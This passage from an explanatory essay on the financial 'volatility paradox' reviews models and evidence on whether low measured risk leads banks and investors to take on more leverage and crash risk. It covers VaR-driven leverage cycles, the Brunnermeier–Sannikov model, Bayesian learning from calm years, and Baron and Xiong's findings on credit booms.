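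The cycle depends on how the bank estimates volatility. Aymanns and Farmer explain that banks would settle at a steady level of leverage if they correctly foresaw volatility and the effect of their own trades, but banks that rely on past prices borrow too much before a crash and sell too much during it. In Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's model, banks do have this foresight. Their loss of capital still makes markets more volatile, but an outside shock has to cause that loss.

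For a small bank, the VaR limit works well even in this simulation. Aymanns and colleagues compared leverage rules while keeping average leverage the same. When the bank was too small to affect prices and outside volatility came in long spells, large losses were smallest under the VaR limit, because cutting leverage in a turbulent period is then prudent. When the bank was about a quarter the size of the fund, roughly constant leverage did better.

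### Why slower adjustment helps

In the standard version of the simulation, the bank closes about 95% of the gap between its actual and target leverage in each step of a little over a month. Aymanns and colleagues found that the market can stay stable at much higher leverage if the bank adjusts more slowly.

After a 1% fall in prices, the bank with leverage of 20 would normally sell 19% of its assets. If it makes only a tenth of that adjustment before the next step, it sells 1.9%. These sales lower the price much less, so the bank has smaller new losses to respond to and measured volatility rises less. The fund also has time to buy before the bank has sold very much. If the bank didn't adjust at all, the loop from falling prices to forced sales would disappear.

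Slowing the bank's buying in good times also matters, because that buying helps inflate the boom. But when the researchers let the bank raise its leverage quickly and made it cut leverage slowly, they found that the slower cuts alone made the market more stable.

A bank that sells more slowly stays above its limit for longer. In the example, a 1% fall leaves the bank with assets of 99 and capital of 4, so its leverage is nearly 25. If prices fall another 4% or so for reasons unrelated to its sales, it will lose all its capital. A single bank might therefore prefer to sell at once, even though all banks would be safer if none of them did. The simulation leaves out defaults and assumes that lenders always provide as much credit as the bank wants, so it makes selling slowly look easier than it would be in a real crisis.

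### Memory and leverage

*Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* models banks that all hold the same asset and update their estimates of risk by combining the old estimate with new data. If a bank gives most of the weight to its old estimate, its leverage settles down. If it gives the old estimate too little weight, its leverage can swing between high and low values or become chaotic, meaning that it never settles into a repeating pattern and that tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

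A bank with a short memory reacts mostly to recent price movements that banks themselves helped to cause, though a short memory may look like good risk management because it helps the bank notice changes quickly. When two banks have the same memory, their leverage ends up moving together, whatever their relative sizes. When one bank is much larger, its memory determines whether both are stable, so a cautious small bank can't protect itself from the swings of a reckless large one.

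In the 2026 paper's model, the instability disappears if the outside shocks are about ten times as large, and leverage settles at a constant level however long the banks' memory is. Of all these models' results, this is the closest to the strongest form of the volatility paradox, because smaller outside shocks turn a stable system into an unstable one.

However, the example is extreme. With the paper's parameter values, its equation for a single bank balances at leverage of about 81 when shocks are small, roughly four times the leverage of a typical real bank, and at about 29 when shocks are ten times as large. Unstable leverage is also not the same as a crisis, and the model leaves out defaults and assumes that banks' relative sizes stay constant.

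Lillo, Livieri and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks*, looked for this kind of instability in data on about 5,000 American commercial banks from 2001 to 2014. They trained a neural network on simulated leverage histories and used it to estimate each real bank's parameters. For a sizable fraction of the banks, the estimates fell in the range where the model can be chaotic, and this was more common among large banks than small ones. A separate test that didn't assume the model gave similar results.

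The study had fewer than 60 quarterly figures for each bank, which is very little data for telling chaos from ordinary noise. Even if the banks' leverage was chaotic, that wouldn't show that VaR limits caused it. These were also commercial banks, which Adrian and Shin had found mostly aimed for constant leverage, so they are not the most likely place to find a cycle driven by measured risk.

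## If the economy itself becomes safer, do crises become rarer?

The banks in the last section borrowed more when their estimates of volatility fell, and some of them got into trouble because those estimates were out of date. Suppose instead that exogenous risk really falls, and that everyone knows it. Brunnermeier and Sannikov coined the term "volatility paradox" for this case. In their model, the economy at first spends less time in crisis as outside shocks get smaller, but crises never disappear, however small the shocks become.

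### Experts and households

The model has two groups of people, experts and households. Experts stand for banks and the firms they lend to, and they use capital such as machines and buildings more productively than households do. In the main example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output a year when an expert runs it and 0.07 when a household does. Ideally, experts would hold all the capital, but they don't have enough money of their own and the model doesn't let them sell shares, so they borrow from households at 5% interest. The debt is safe, which means any loss on the experts' capital falls entirely on the experts.

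Outside shocks make all capital more or less productive at once than people expected. The model's exogenous risk is the standard deviation of these shocks, which is 10% a year in the main example.

A single number, the experts' share of total wealth, describes the state of this economy. If experts own all the capital, worth 100, and owe households 70, their share is 30% and their leverage is 3.3.

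Experts are less patient than households, so they would like to spend their profits. But they know that crises happen and make capital cheap, so they keep some money in the business. Once their share of wealth is high enough, they pay out any further profits. In the main example, this happens at a share of 47%, when their leverage is 2.1. The economy tends to return to this point after small shocks.

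Near the payout point, experts absorb a small loss by reducing payouts, and the price of capital hardly changes. After a long run of bad shocks, payouts are already zero, so experts reduce their risk by selling capital to households. Households offer less for it because they can't use it as well, so the price falls and the experts lose more.

Experts in the model know the odds of every shock and how prices will respond, and each becomes more cautious when the others borrow more. But each expert is too small to affect prices on their own, so none takes into account how their sales hurt everyone else.

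### How a small loss grows

Suppose experts hold all the capital, which is worth 100, and owe 80. A shock destroys 1% of the capital, so their net worth falls from 20 to 19. Their share of wealth drops by about 4%, from 20% to 19.2%.

Suppose also that the price of capital falls by 0.1% for every 1% drop in the experts' share. The price then falls by 0.4%, which costs the experts more money and lowers the price by another 0.16%, and so on. Brunnermeier and Sannikov use φ for the fraction of each loss that returns as a further loss, which is 0.4 here. The sum 1 + φ + φ² + … equals 1/(1 − φ), so the 1% shock lowers the value of capital by about 1.67% in total.

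If the price were twice as sensitive, φ would be 0.8 and the total fall would triple to 5%. Higher leverage also increases φ, because the same loss then reduces the experts' share by more.

In the main example, φ peaks at about 0.4. It is zero at the payout point, so someone who measured volatility only in good times would see only the exogenous 10% and miss the feedback.

### What happens as exogenous risk falls

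Brunnermeier and Sannikov solved the model for five levels of exogenous risk. The times below start from the payout point. They are in years if the model's interest rate is annual.

| | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak endogenous risk | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.36% | 6.33% |
| Peak endogenous risk ÷ exogenous risk | 0.66 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 63.2 |
| Volatility of volatility near the payout point | 9.58% | 13.75% | 35.33% | 127% | 239% |
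| Expected time until households start buying capital | 24.2 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Share of time when households hold some capital | 14.16% | 6.8% | 3.35% | 3.12% | 3.14% |
| Share of time when households hold over half | 6.74% | 2.15% | 0.47% | 0.28% | 0.31% |

Exogenous risk falls by a factor of 100 across the table, but peak endogenous risk barely changes. This requires the highest value of φ to rise from about 0.4 to 0.98, at which point each loss causes another almost as large in the next round.

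When exogenous risk falls from 10% to 0.1%, total volatility at the worst moment, exogenous and endogenous together, falls from about 16.6% to 6.4%. But the worst moment is a much bigger shock compared with normal conditions, because volatility rises to 64 times its normal level instead of 1.7 times.

The economy also spends less time in crisis. When exogenous risk drops from 10% to 5%, the share of time with some capital misallocated falls by about half, and the share with most of it misallocated falls by two thirds. Both are lower still at 1%. Below that, the share of time with some capital misallocated levels off at just over 3%, and the final rise from 3.12% to 3.14% is too small to mean much.

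The expected time until households start buying is less reassuring. As exogenous risk falls, it rises from 24.2 to 31.8 and then falls to 3.1. At very low exogenous risk, experts get into trouble sooner, but they presumably also recover sooner, since the share of time in crisis stays about the same.

The model's formulas suggest why recovery gets faster. In a very deep crisis, experts earn about 5 percentage points more on capital than they pay in interest. They use leverage of about 6 when exogenous risk is 10%, but about 21 when it is 5%. The higher leverage makes their profits much larger relative to their own money, so they rebuild it more quickly.

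### How far experts let their cushions shrink

Crises persist because experts respond to lower exogenous risk by keeping less of their own money in the business. Their leverage at the payout point rises from 2.1 when exogenous risk is 10% to 3.0 at 5%, 6.4 at 1% and 10.1 at 0.1%. If they kept the cushion they chose at 10%, shocks a hundredth as large would almost never force them to sell.

The experts still increase their borrowing much less than a value-at-risk limit would allow, since leverage under that rule would rise a hundredfold. In normal times, the volatility of their own capital falls from about 21% a year to 1%, so their extra borrowing offsets only a small part of the fall in exogenous risk. They keep a cushion even when outside shocks are tiny because they know that prices can still collapse in a crisis.

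Brunnermeier and Sannikov softened their claim before publication. Their February 2011 draft already had the wording about volatility spikes quoted in the first section. In the abstract published in 2014, they wrote only that endogenous risk "persists in crisis even for very low levels of exogenous risk".

The published wording fits the table better. The older wording has some support in the last two columns, where trouble arrives sooner, and in the volatility of volatility, which rises throughout. The published introduction still describes low-risk environments as "conducive to greater buildup of systemic risk". That is true if systemic risk means leverage and amplification, but misleading if readers take it to mean more time in crisis.

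### Why the buyers matter more than the shocks

Exogenous risk has little effect on peak endogenous risk. Brunnermeier and Sannikov found that the most important factor is illiquidity, by which they mean how much less capital is worth when experts can't hold it. In their main example, capital would be worth 1.2 if experts could always hold all of it, and 0.8 if households had to hold it forever. Making households less productive, which lowers the second price, raised peak endogenous risk significantly.

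Buyers in a crisis care about how far the price could still fall. Suppose a household is sure that it can sell a machine for 100 in a year. At 5% interest, and ignoring what the machine produces in the meantime, it would pay about 95 today. If there is an even chance that the machine will sell for only 60, the household would pay about 76. That drop comes from the possible resale price of 60, and the size of the shock that started the crisis doesn't enter the calculation.

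In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, recovery from a shock is uncertain, and fear of a long slump pushes asset prices down much further than in earlier models of financial crises. Those models assumed that the economy would certainly recover, so a small discount was enough to attract buyers. In 2000 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota pointed out that such models couldn't explain large crises.

The main example assumes that people don't mind risk for its own sake. Brunnermeier and Sannikov also solved a version in which everyone is risk-averse, and peak endogenous risk was again slightly higher when exogenous risk was 5% than when it was 10%. But cautious experts use less leverage, so the economy is less likely to get stuck in a deep slump.

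### A calm economy and a calm decade

The table compares economies with permanently different levels of exogenous risk. Minsky's claim was that a single economy becomes more fragile during a long calm. Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model doesn't support that claim, because in it a run of good shocks raises the experts' share of wealth and takes the economy further from a crisis. *Rational Sentiments and Financial Frictions* (Khorrami and Mendo, 2024) makes the same point about standard models of this kind, in which booms that come from good fundamentals always make a crisis less likely.

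The experts' leverage also moves in the opposite direction from Minsky's story, rising when they lose money and falling when they do well. Adrian and Shin found that the leverage of Wall Street's broker-dealers, by contrast, rose in booms.

*Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (Adrian and Boyarchenko, 2012) gets closer to Minsky by giving banks a limit similar to value at risk. The typical size of outside shocks is fixed in the model, so any change in volatility comes from how banks and households behave. If the banks' wealth falls below a set share of total wealth, they default on part of their debt, and households have to cut their spending sharply. In 10,000 simulations, lower volatility today went with higher leverage and a higher chance of default over the next six months.

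The first half of that result follows from the model's assumption that the limit always binds, which forces leverage to be high whenever volatility is low. The link from leverage to default is a finding, but it is loose, because the simulated banks sometimes default when their leverage is fairly low and sometimes keep high leverage for a long time without defaulting.

When Adrian and Boyarchenko replaced the limit with constant leverage, amplification and defaults both disappeared. We couldn't expect a constant limit on real banks to do as much. In the constant-leverage version, the banks' debt loses value in step with their assets, so a 1% fall in assets lowers debt and capital by 1% each, which leaves leverage unchanged and forces no sales. Real depositors expect their money back in full, so a real bank that aims for constant leverage still has to sell assets after a loss.

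Constant leverage also has a drawback in the model. With the flexible limit, the economy grows faster and consumption is steadier in normal times, and households can be better off overall even though banks occasionally default.

Khorrami and Mendo show that a quiet boom can also be dangerous when the calm comes from shared expectations. If everyone expects steady prices, experts are willing to hold more capital, which keeps its price high. If everyone becomes afraid of volatile prices, experts sell and the price falls, which justifies the fear. People's expectations are correct in both cases. In their simulations, large busts tend to follow years of high prices, low volatility and low rewards for taking risk.

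This looks more like 2008 than Brunnermeier and Sannikov's slow slide into crisis does. But Khorrami and Mendo prove that such expectations can support almost any level of volatility and any speed of recovery. A theory this flexible is hard to test, and a good fit to one crisis is only weak evidence for it.

### Panics in a steady economy

The strongest version of the paradox in this group of models depends on sudden panics. *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* (Mendo, 2020) adds them to an economy of experts and households much like the one above.

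A panic starts when people suddenly doubt that experts can repay their debts and expect households to end up with all the capital. The price of capital then drops to what households would pay. If experts can still repay at that price, nothing else happens. If they can't, the panic is self-fulfilling, because they go bankrupt and households end up with all the capital.

If the price dropped by 30%, the largest fall in Mendo's numerical example, experts with assets of 100 would have 70 left. That would be enough to repay debts of 60, so the panic would fail, but not debts of 75, in which case it would succeed. In general, a panic can succeed if leverage multiplied by the possible price drop is more than one, which for a 30% drop means leverage above 3.3.

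Smaller outside shocks raise both of these numbers, which increases exposure to panics. Experts borrow more, and because they then hold more of the capital, its price is higher and has further to fall. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy still become milder. Experts amplify each shock more than before, but Mendo proves that this only partly offsets the smaller size of the shocks.

The experts can be rich enough to hold all the capital through ordinary shocks but owe so much that a panic would ruin them. Mendo calls this a risky low-volatility environment. Until the panic comes, output behaves exactly as it would in an economy with perfect financial markets, so nobody could detect the danger from growth figures, however many years they covered. They would have to look at the experts' debts. As outside shocks get smaller, the economy spends more time in this position and less in a safe one.

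Mendo measures overall instability by the average variance of output growth, including crashes. In the numerical example, reducing outside shocks makes the economy more stable when they are large but less stable when they are already small, because the added risk of panic then offsets more than 100% of the gain. Reducing small shocks further also leaves people worse off. The strongest of the three claims in the first section therefore holds when shocks are small, even though everyone understands the risks.

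That result depends on experts not protecting themselves, and in Mendo's model they don't, for two reasons. The first is that a bankrupt expert can't lose any more, so further losses fall on the lenders, who charge more interest to make up for it. Mendo shows that the risk of panic then makes capital less attractive to experts and households by the same amount, so the experts' share of capital and the price of capital stay the same.

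The second reason is the assumption that experts who play safe face a prohibitive penalty for earning less than their peers. Mendo defends it with the example of Tiger Management, an investment firm that stayed out of the dot-com bubble but couldn't hold out long enough to benefit from the crash. Wojnilower's advice to bankers in the 1960s, to stay with the majority, suggests that the pressure to match peers is real. But assuming a prohibitive penalty is extreme, and without one some experts might choose to play safe.

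Mendo chose the numbers in the example to produce a crash about every 35 years, so the frequency of crashes isn't a finding either. If people in very steady economies lost confidence less often, the rise in instability would be smaller.

### When the paradox weakens

In the main version of Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, experts pay the same interest rate however much they borrow. The economists also tried a version in which any expert's capital can suddenly be destroyed. If an expert can't repay, lenders must pay to verify that the capital is really gone, and they pass the expected cost on to borrowers. Suppose each extra unit of leverage adds one percentage point to the interest rate.

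| Exogenous risk | Leverage at the payout point, no extra cost | Leverage at the payout point, with extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.40 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| 1% | 6.4 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 1.41 |

With the extra cost, experts keep almost the same cushion when exogenous risk falls. The shocks are smaller, so crises should become much rarer. The paradox therefore arises only if borrowing is cheap even for people who already owe a lot. This was probably nearly true before 2008, when the low price of insurance against bank defaults suggested that lenders saw little danger in lending to highly leveraged banks.

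The same comparison shows how a safety measure can backfire. Suppose experts start to insure one another against the sudden loss of their capital. Each is now safer, so the extra borrowing cost disappears. Leverage changes from the level in the right-hand column of the table to the level in the middle one, and the system becomes less stable. Brunnermeier and Sannikov suggest that mortgage securitization, in which lenders bundle home loans and sell them to other institutions, may have had this effect.

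A more basic assumption is that experts can't pass on their losses from shocks that hit everyone. Brunnermeier and Sannikov acknowledge that the effects on the wider economy "would go away" if experts could hedge all such risks. In *Dynamic Self-Fulfilling Fire Sales*, Khorrami and Mendo (2024) let experts hedge every risk that comes from the real economy. Outside shocks can then never cause forced sales, and there is an equilibrium in which experts always hold all the capital and no crisis occurs.

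But another equilibrium is possible, in which experts treat some irrelevant event as a signal to sell. If each expert expects the others to sell, they all expect the price to fall, so selling makes sense for anyone with debts. There is no market for insurance against this event, because it matters only if people react to it.

Khorrami and Mendo prove that the original model approaches this kind of economy as exogenous risk shrinks towards zero. The crises that remain when outside shocks have almost vanished are therefore coordination problems. The shocks do little damage themselves, but everyone uses them to decide when to sell.

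How bad these crises are depends on what people believe about the worst case. Brunnermeier and Sannikov assume in their model that experts end up selling everything as their wealth runs out. If people instead expect experts to keep half of the capital even then, sales are smaller and prices are less volatile. Khorrami and Mendo find a range of such outcomes, from full fire sales to almost none. They also give a reason to expect the full fire sale, which is the only outcome left if people think the irrelevant event has even a tiny real effect and experts face an extremely loose limit on leverage.

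Khorrami and Mendo also let experts sell shares in their capital, so that outside investors bear part of any loss. As the fraction experts must keep shrinks towards zero, fire sales remain possible, but in the numerical example their probability also falls to zero, which smaller shocks could not achieve.

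## How much should a long calm change anyone's mind about risk?

The experts and households in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model know the odds of every shock, but real lenders have to estimate the odds of a crisis from history. A long calm is part of that history, so they would be wrong to ignore it. Crises are so rare, though, that even a few decades without one are fairly weak evidence of how often they happen.

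### Twenty quiet years

Suppose that crises strike in either 1% or 5% of years, and that a lender initially thinks both rates are equally likely. The expected rate is then 3% a year. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 20 years without a crisis is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If it is 5%, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Twenty calm years are 2.3 times as likely under the 1% rate. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability of the 1% rate rises from 50% to about 70%, and the expected rate falls to about 2.2%.

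A lender who wants to keep expected loss constant can then multiply exposure by 3/2.2, which means taking on about a third more.

| Calm years | Probability of the safer rate | Expected yearly rate | Extra exposure at constant expected loss | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% | 0% | – |
| 5 | 55% | 2.8% | 7% | 45% |
| 20 | 70% | 2.2% | 35% | 14% |
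| 25 | 74% | 2.1% | 46% | 11% |
| 50 | 89% | 1.5% | 107% | 6% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% | 182% | 3% |

On these assumptions, a lender needs 47 calm years to justify doubling its exposure. The bank that followed a value-at-risk limit could raise its leverage by 39% just two years after volatility halved. Volatility is much easier to estimate than the chance of a crisis, because a year contains about 250 daily returns but usually no crises. A bank can therefore correctly conclude that volatility has halved while learning almost nothing about how likely a crisis is.

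The lender should also revise much faster after a crisis than during a calm. A crisis is five times as likely under the worse rate, so if one struck in the twenty-first year, the probability of the safer rate would drop from 70% to 31%. It would take another 39 calm years to bring it back to 70%.

These figures depend on the starting belief. A lender who was initially 90% sure of the 5% rate would still be 80% sure after 20 calm years, and could justify only about 10% more exposure.

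The table's last column doesn't require a starting belief. It gives the yearly crisis rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance. For 25 years, solving (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05 gives *p* = 11%. (Dividing 3 by the number of years gives a quick approximation.) The result is an upper bound rather than an estimate. Few people would guess that crises happen in one year out of nine, but 25 clean years can't rule that out on their own. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 300 clean years.

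### When the old years describe a different system

Even the extra third of exposure is too much if the system changed during the 20-year record, because the calculation assumes the odds stayed the same throughout. If lenders adopted a new kind of mortgage 15 years ago, only the last 15 years show how it performs. If they began selling it to much weaker borrowers five years ago, perhaps only those five years are relevant, and they justify about 7% more exposure.

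Increasing exposure changes the system too. Suppose a bank had leverage of 10 throughout the calm, so that a 10% fall in asset prices would have wiped out its capital. If it now takes on 35% more assets with the same capital, its leverage rises to 13.5 and a 7.4% fall would wipe it out. The bank would have survived any year of the calm in which prices fell by 8% or 9%, but the same fall would now make it fail.

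The bank can partly correct for this by counting the falls of more than 7.4% in old prices. But those prices don't show how other banks would have reacted if they too had been more indebted. With higher leverage, the same initial fall would have set off larger forced sales, so the old prices understate how far the market could have dropped. Similarly, the engineers of the Millennium Bridge couldn't tell from small crowds how the bridge would move under a large one.

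*Learning, Expectations, and the Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Guzman and Howitt, 2015) describes a learning rule meant to allow for such changes. While people are forecasting economic growth well, they average all the data they consider relevant, so each new year has less influence than the one before. When their recent errors become unusually large, they suspect that the economy has changed and give new data more weight. The rule is sensible, but it responds only to surprises. Rising debt may cause no surprises until the crisis itself, and in the meantime people will keep relying on data from years when debt was lower.

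### Learning from a good run

Guzman and Howitt's main result is that Minsky's story requires some kind of learning. People who already know the true odds have no reason to change their minds after calm years. But if they have to learn the odds, they come to believe after a long period of steady, high growth that the economy has become permanently steadier, whether they use Bayes' rule or the simpler rule above. They would then normally cut their precautionary saving and borrow more. Guzman and Howitt take this last claim from standard theory and do not model the crisis that might follow.

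*Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle* (Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues, 2011) models banks that can invest in a safer or a riskier project. For each unit invested, the safer project returns 1.37 in a good period and 0.78 in a bad one, while the riskier project returns 1.89 in a good period and 0.19 in a bad one. These payoffs never change. Banks and their creditors don't know how often good periods occur, so they use Bayes' rule to learn from what they see. A bank that defaults suffers a penalty proportional to the amount it fails to repay.

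The banks are at first 82% confident that the next period will be good, and they invest only in the safer project. After one good period, their confidence rises to 87%, and they put 65% of their money into the riskier project and borrow almost three times as much as before. Creditors know about the switch but charge a slightly lower interest rate, because they also think a bad period has become less likely.

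| | At the start | After one good period |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a bad period | 18% | 13% |
| Share of assets lost in a bad period | 22% | 60% |
| Share of debt unpaid in a bad period | 52% | 64% |
| Expected share of debt unpaid | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Amount unpaid in a bad period | 2.35 | 8.02 |

The size of the offset depends on how one measures the loss. If the share of debt unpaid in a bad period had stayed at 52%, the expected unpaid share would have fallen from 9.1% to about 6.6%. It fell only to 8.2%, so the banks' response offset roughly 60% of the gain per dollar borrowed. But the banks also borrowed much more, so the expected loss in money (the chance of a bad period times the amount unpaid) rose to about two and a half times its old level.

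Leverage explains less of this than the switch to the riskier project does, so someone who watched only leverage would miss most of the change. Because the good period roughly doubles the banks' capital, the model's figures imply that the ratio of assets to capital rises only from about 3.8 to 4.6.

These results are sensitive to the numbers that Bhattacharya and colleagues chose. In the model, good periods occur at one of two rates, 90% or 29%. When the researchers raised the higher rate from 90% to about 91%, the offset for each dollar lent rose from about 60% to over 90%. The model shows that people who learn correctly can undo most of a gain in safety, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much they usually undo.

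The risks of a financial innovation are hard to learn because it has so little history. Boz and Mendoza (2014), in *Financial Innovation, the Discovery of Risk, and the U.S. Credit Crisis*, model households that borrow against their property. Lenders accept much more debt for a given value of property in some years than in others, and households don't know how long easy credit tends to last. When credit is easy in all of the first years after the innovation, households become too confident that it will stay easy, and they borrow more. Their demand pushes up property prices, which lets them borrow still more. The first year of tight credit makes them too pessimistic, and the process reverses, with falling prices reducing how much they can borrow.

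Such confidence can build quickly without any error of logic. Suppose a household starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% that easy credit will last another year as equally likely. Its estimate starts at 50% and rises to 10/11, or about 91%, after nine easy years in a row.

Boz and Mendoza found that learning and falling collateral values produce larger swings together than either does alone. In their 2010 working paper, the model accounts for 69% of the growth in American household debt between 1997 and 2006, and 53% of the rise in house prices. But it doesn't explain why credit became tight, because, as Bhattacharya and colleagues point out, it takes the change in lending conditions as given.

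*Dynamics of Innovation and Risk* (Biais, Rochet and Woolley, 2015) models a new industry in which managers can make an effort to limit the damage from a shock, and everyone is learning how likely shocks are. As quiet years pass, confidence grows and more managers enter. Eventually the industry also attracts managers who are bad at preventing losses and make little effort to do so. The longer the boom lasts, the larger the losses if a shock comes.

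Suppose ten careful managers and ten careless ones could each run a project that earns 5 a year. A shock would cost each careful manager 50 and each careless one 100. If everyone thinks the chance of a shock is 8% a year, only the careful managers run their projects. They earn 50 in total, and their expected loss is 8% of 500, or 40. If quiet years lower the estimate to 4%, the careless managers run their projects too. Total earnings are now 100, and the expected loss is 4% of 1,500, or 60.

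The chance of a shock has halved and the exposure has tripled, so the offset is 200%. Yet the industry's expected profit has risen from 10 to 40. So expected losses can rise, which is the strongest version of the volatility paradox, even when nobody has made a mistake. But if the chance of a shock is actually still 8%, the expected loss is 120 and the industry loses money on average.

Biais and colleagues found that careless managers enter even in the first-best, where investors can see how much effort each manager makes. They also show that too many careless managers enter when investors can't see that effort, because investors then have to pay managers extra to take care, and the extra pay attracts more careless managers.

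A market can also behave as if it were learning even when nobody in it changes their mind. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models lenders who permanently disagree about the future. When borrowers repay, the optimists who lent to them grow richer, and total borrowing rises. Suppose an optimist expects a crisis in 1% of years and a pessimist in 5%, and each starts with $100. If the optimist earns 10% a year while the pessimist holds cash, the optimist has $259 after ten good years. The average of their estimates, weighted by wealth, has fallen from 3% to 2.1%, slightly below the Bayesian's estimate after 20 years.

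### Neglecting the worst case

All of these learners still think a crisis is possible. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2010), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, assume that investors don't consider certain unlikely risks at all. Investors want securities with safe cash flows, so banks design new ones that look safe but would lose money if a neglected risk occurred. Since buyers demand no compensation for that risk, banks sell too many of these securities. When investors notice the risk, they rush back to traditional safe assets. The volume of the new securities makes markets fragile, even if nobody has borrowed to buy them.

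The best-known evidence for neglect comes from Baron and Xiong's *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (2017), which covers bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. Bank shareholders are a good group to study because they lose heavily in a crisis, while governments often protect depositors and other creditors.

Baron and Xiong measured how fast bank lending had grown relative to national output over the previous three years. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 30% in a country's bank share index within one quarter, measured in logarithms and relative to the short-term interest rate. The chance of a crash within three years averaged 19%, and it was 5.4 percentage points higher when credit growth was one standard deviation higher.

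If shareholders had recognized this danger, they would have paid less for bank shares and earned higher average returns as compensation. Baron and Xiong instead found that the same increase in credit growth lowered the average return over the next three years by 11.4 percentage points. After credit booms in the top 5% of a country's past experience, the average three-year log return was −37.3%, or about 31% worse than cash.

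A greater appetite for risk can't easily explain this. Looser risk limits of the kind Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand modelled might lead investors to accept a small reward for holding bank shares. But investors wouldn't knowingly hold shares they expected to do much worse than cash, because they could sell them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The −37.3% figure is based on 19 separate three-year observations, several of them from the 2008 crisis. When Baron and Xiong grouped simultaneous booms in different countries into 19 historical episodes and weighted each equally, the average was −18.0%, barely distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis gives a similar figure, −17.4%.

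Crashes also explain only part of the poor returns. Higher credit growth lowered the median return by about two thirds as much as it lowered the average, and a few extreme crashes hardly affect a median. So shareholders seem to have been too optimistic about ordinary outcomes as well as disasters, unless a greater appetite for risk explains some of the drop in the median.

Baron and Xiong sorted their data by credit growth, which can also be fast in turbulent times. Their results therefore show that investors misjudged risk during credit booms, but not that calm caused the misjudgement. Testing whether it did would require measuring how long risk had been low.

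### Telling bad luck from neglect

An unlucky Bayesian and an investor who neglects crises can look identical just before a crash, because both have increased their exposure and are about to lose a lot of money. Several kinds of evidence could distinguish them.

The most direct evidence of how much a calm has changed people's minds is what they say in surveys and what they pay for crash insurance. In the first example, 20 calm years should lower a lender's estimate of the crisis rate from 3% to about 2.2%. If surveys or insurance prices implied a fall to almost nothing, learning from the record couldn't explain it. Insurance prices are harder to interpret than survey answers because they also depend on how much people dislike risk.

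Baron and Xiong cite two studies of the American housing boom. Foote, Gerardi and Willen argued that leading investment banks knew a housing crash was possible but gave it too low a probability, which is a milder error than ignoring the possibility. Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that people who worked in mortgage securitization bought second homes more aggressively than comparison groups, and lost money as a result. They are unlikely to have done this if they privately expected a crash.

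Average errors over many episodes are also informative. Bayesians with reasonable starting beliefs can be unlucky individually, but their errors should roughly cancel out over many countries and decades, and information they already had should not predict those errors. Baron and Xiong used only past data to identify each boom, and bank lending figures were public at the time, yet the returns that followed were predictably poor.

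But investors may not have known how to interpret those figures. Credit growth alone explains only 13% of the variation in three-year returns. Even by 2012, an investor with only American data would have found no statistically clear relationship. In the 1950s and early 1960s, an investor who studied the previous 20 years would have found that bank shares did well after large credit booms. Baron and Xiong suggest that rapid productivity growth and strict regulation may have made booms harmless in that era.

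Those investors had a lucky sample, and their optimism was probably reasonable. Investors in 2006 had much less excuse. According to Baron and Xiong, the relationship had been visible in past data since at least the 1980s, so investors who still ignored it were neglecting available evidence. Luck can also lead to neglect, if people learn from a lucky period and then stop looking for contrary evidence.

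### The case for updating

Refusing to learn from a clean record is also a mistake. Imagine a large number of economies, half with an annual crisis rate of 1% and half with a rate of 5%. Of those that go 20 years without a crisis, about 70% are the safer kind. A lender who still assumed a 3% rate for all of them would be too cautious on average and would turn down loans worth making. In the example of the new industry, if the chance of a shock is 4%, the expected profit is 40 when all managers take part, but only 30 if the careless ones ignore the quiet years and stay out.

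A long calm is the best evidence of safety when people keep doing what they did during it. Twenty years of safe lending to borrowers with large deposits is good evidence about the next such borrower, but much weaker evidence about borrowers with no deposit. Likewise, a year of reliable work by an AI system is good evidence about similar work.

Caution can also outlast the danger. Baron and Xiong found that after the sharpest credit contractions, those in the bottom 5% of a country's past experience, bank shares beat cash by 28.3% over the next three years, measured in log returns. Part of this may have been fair compensation, since investors who have just lost money demand more for taking risks. But part may have arisen because investors gave too much weight to the recent disaster, as the households in Boz and Mendoza's model do after their first year of tight credit.

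## Have crises followed quiet periods in the historical record?

A typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, so one country's history contains too few crises to test whether calm makes them more likely. Researchers therefore pool the records of many countries to compare the calm periods that ended in a crisis with the many that didn't.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, examined this question for 60 countries, using data up to 2010. Only the American and British records go back to 1800, and the average country has 62 years of data. Banking crisis dates come from a database by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In it, a crisis occurs when one or more financial institutions close, merge or are taken over by the government, or when an important one receives large-scale government help.

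### Calm compared with what?

For each country and year, Danielsson and colleagues calculated volatility as the standard deviation of 12 monthly inflation-adjusted share returns. They used returns from July to June, so the last return came at least six months before the year a crisis began. By then, trouble at the banks might already have been moving share prices.

A volatility of 16% is average for a developed country but calm for an emerging one, where the average is 23%. What counts as normal also drifts over the decades. Danielsson and colleagues therefore compared each country with its own past. They drew a smooth trend, τ, through the volatility figures, σ, by minimizing

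Σ(σₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]².

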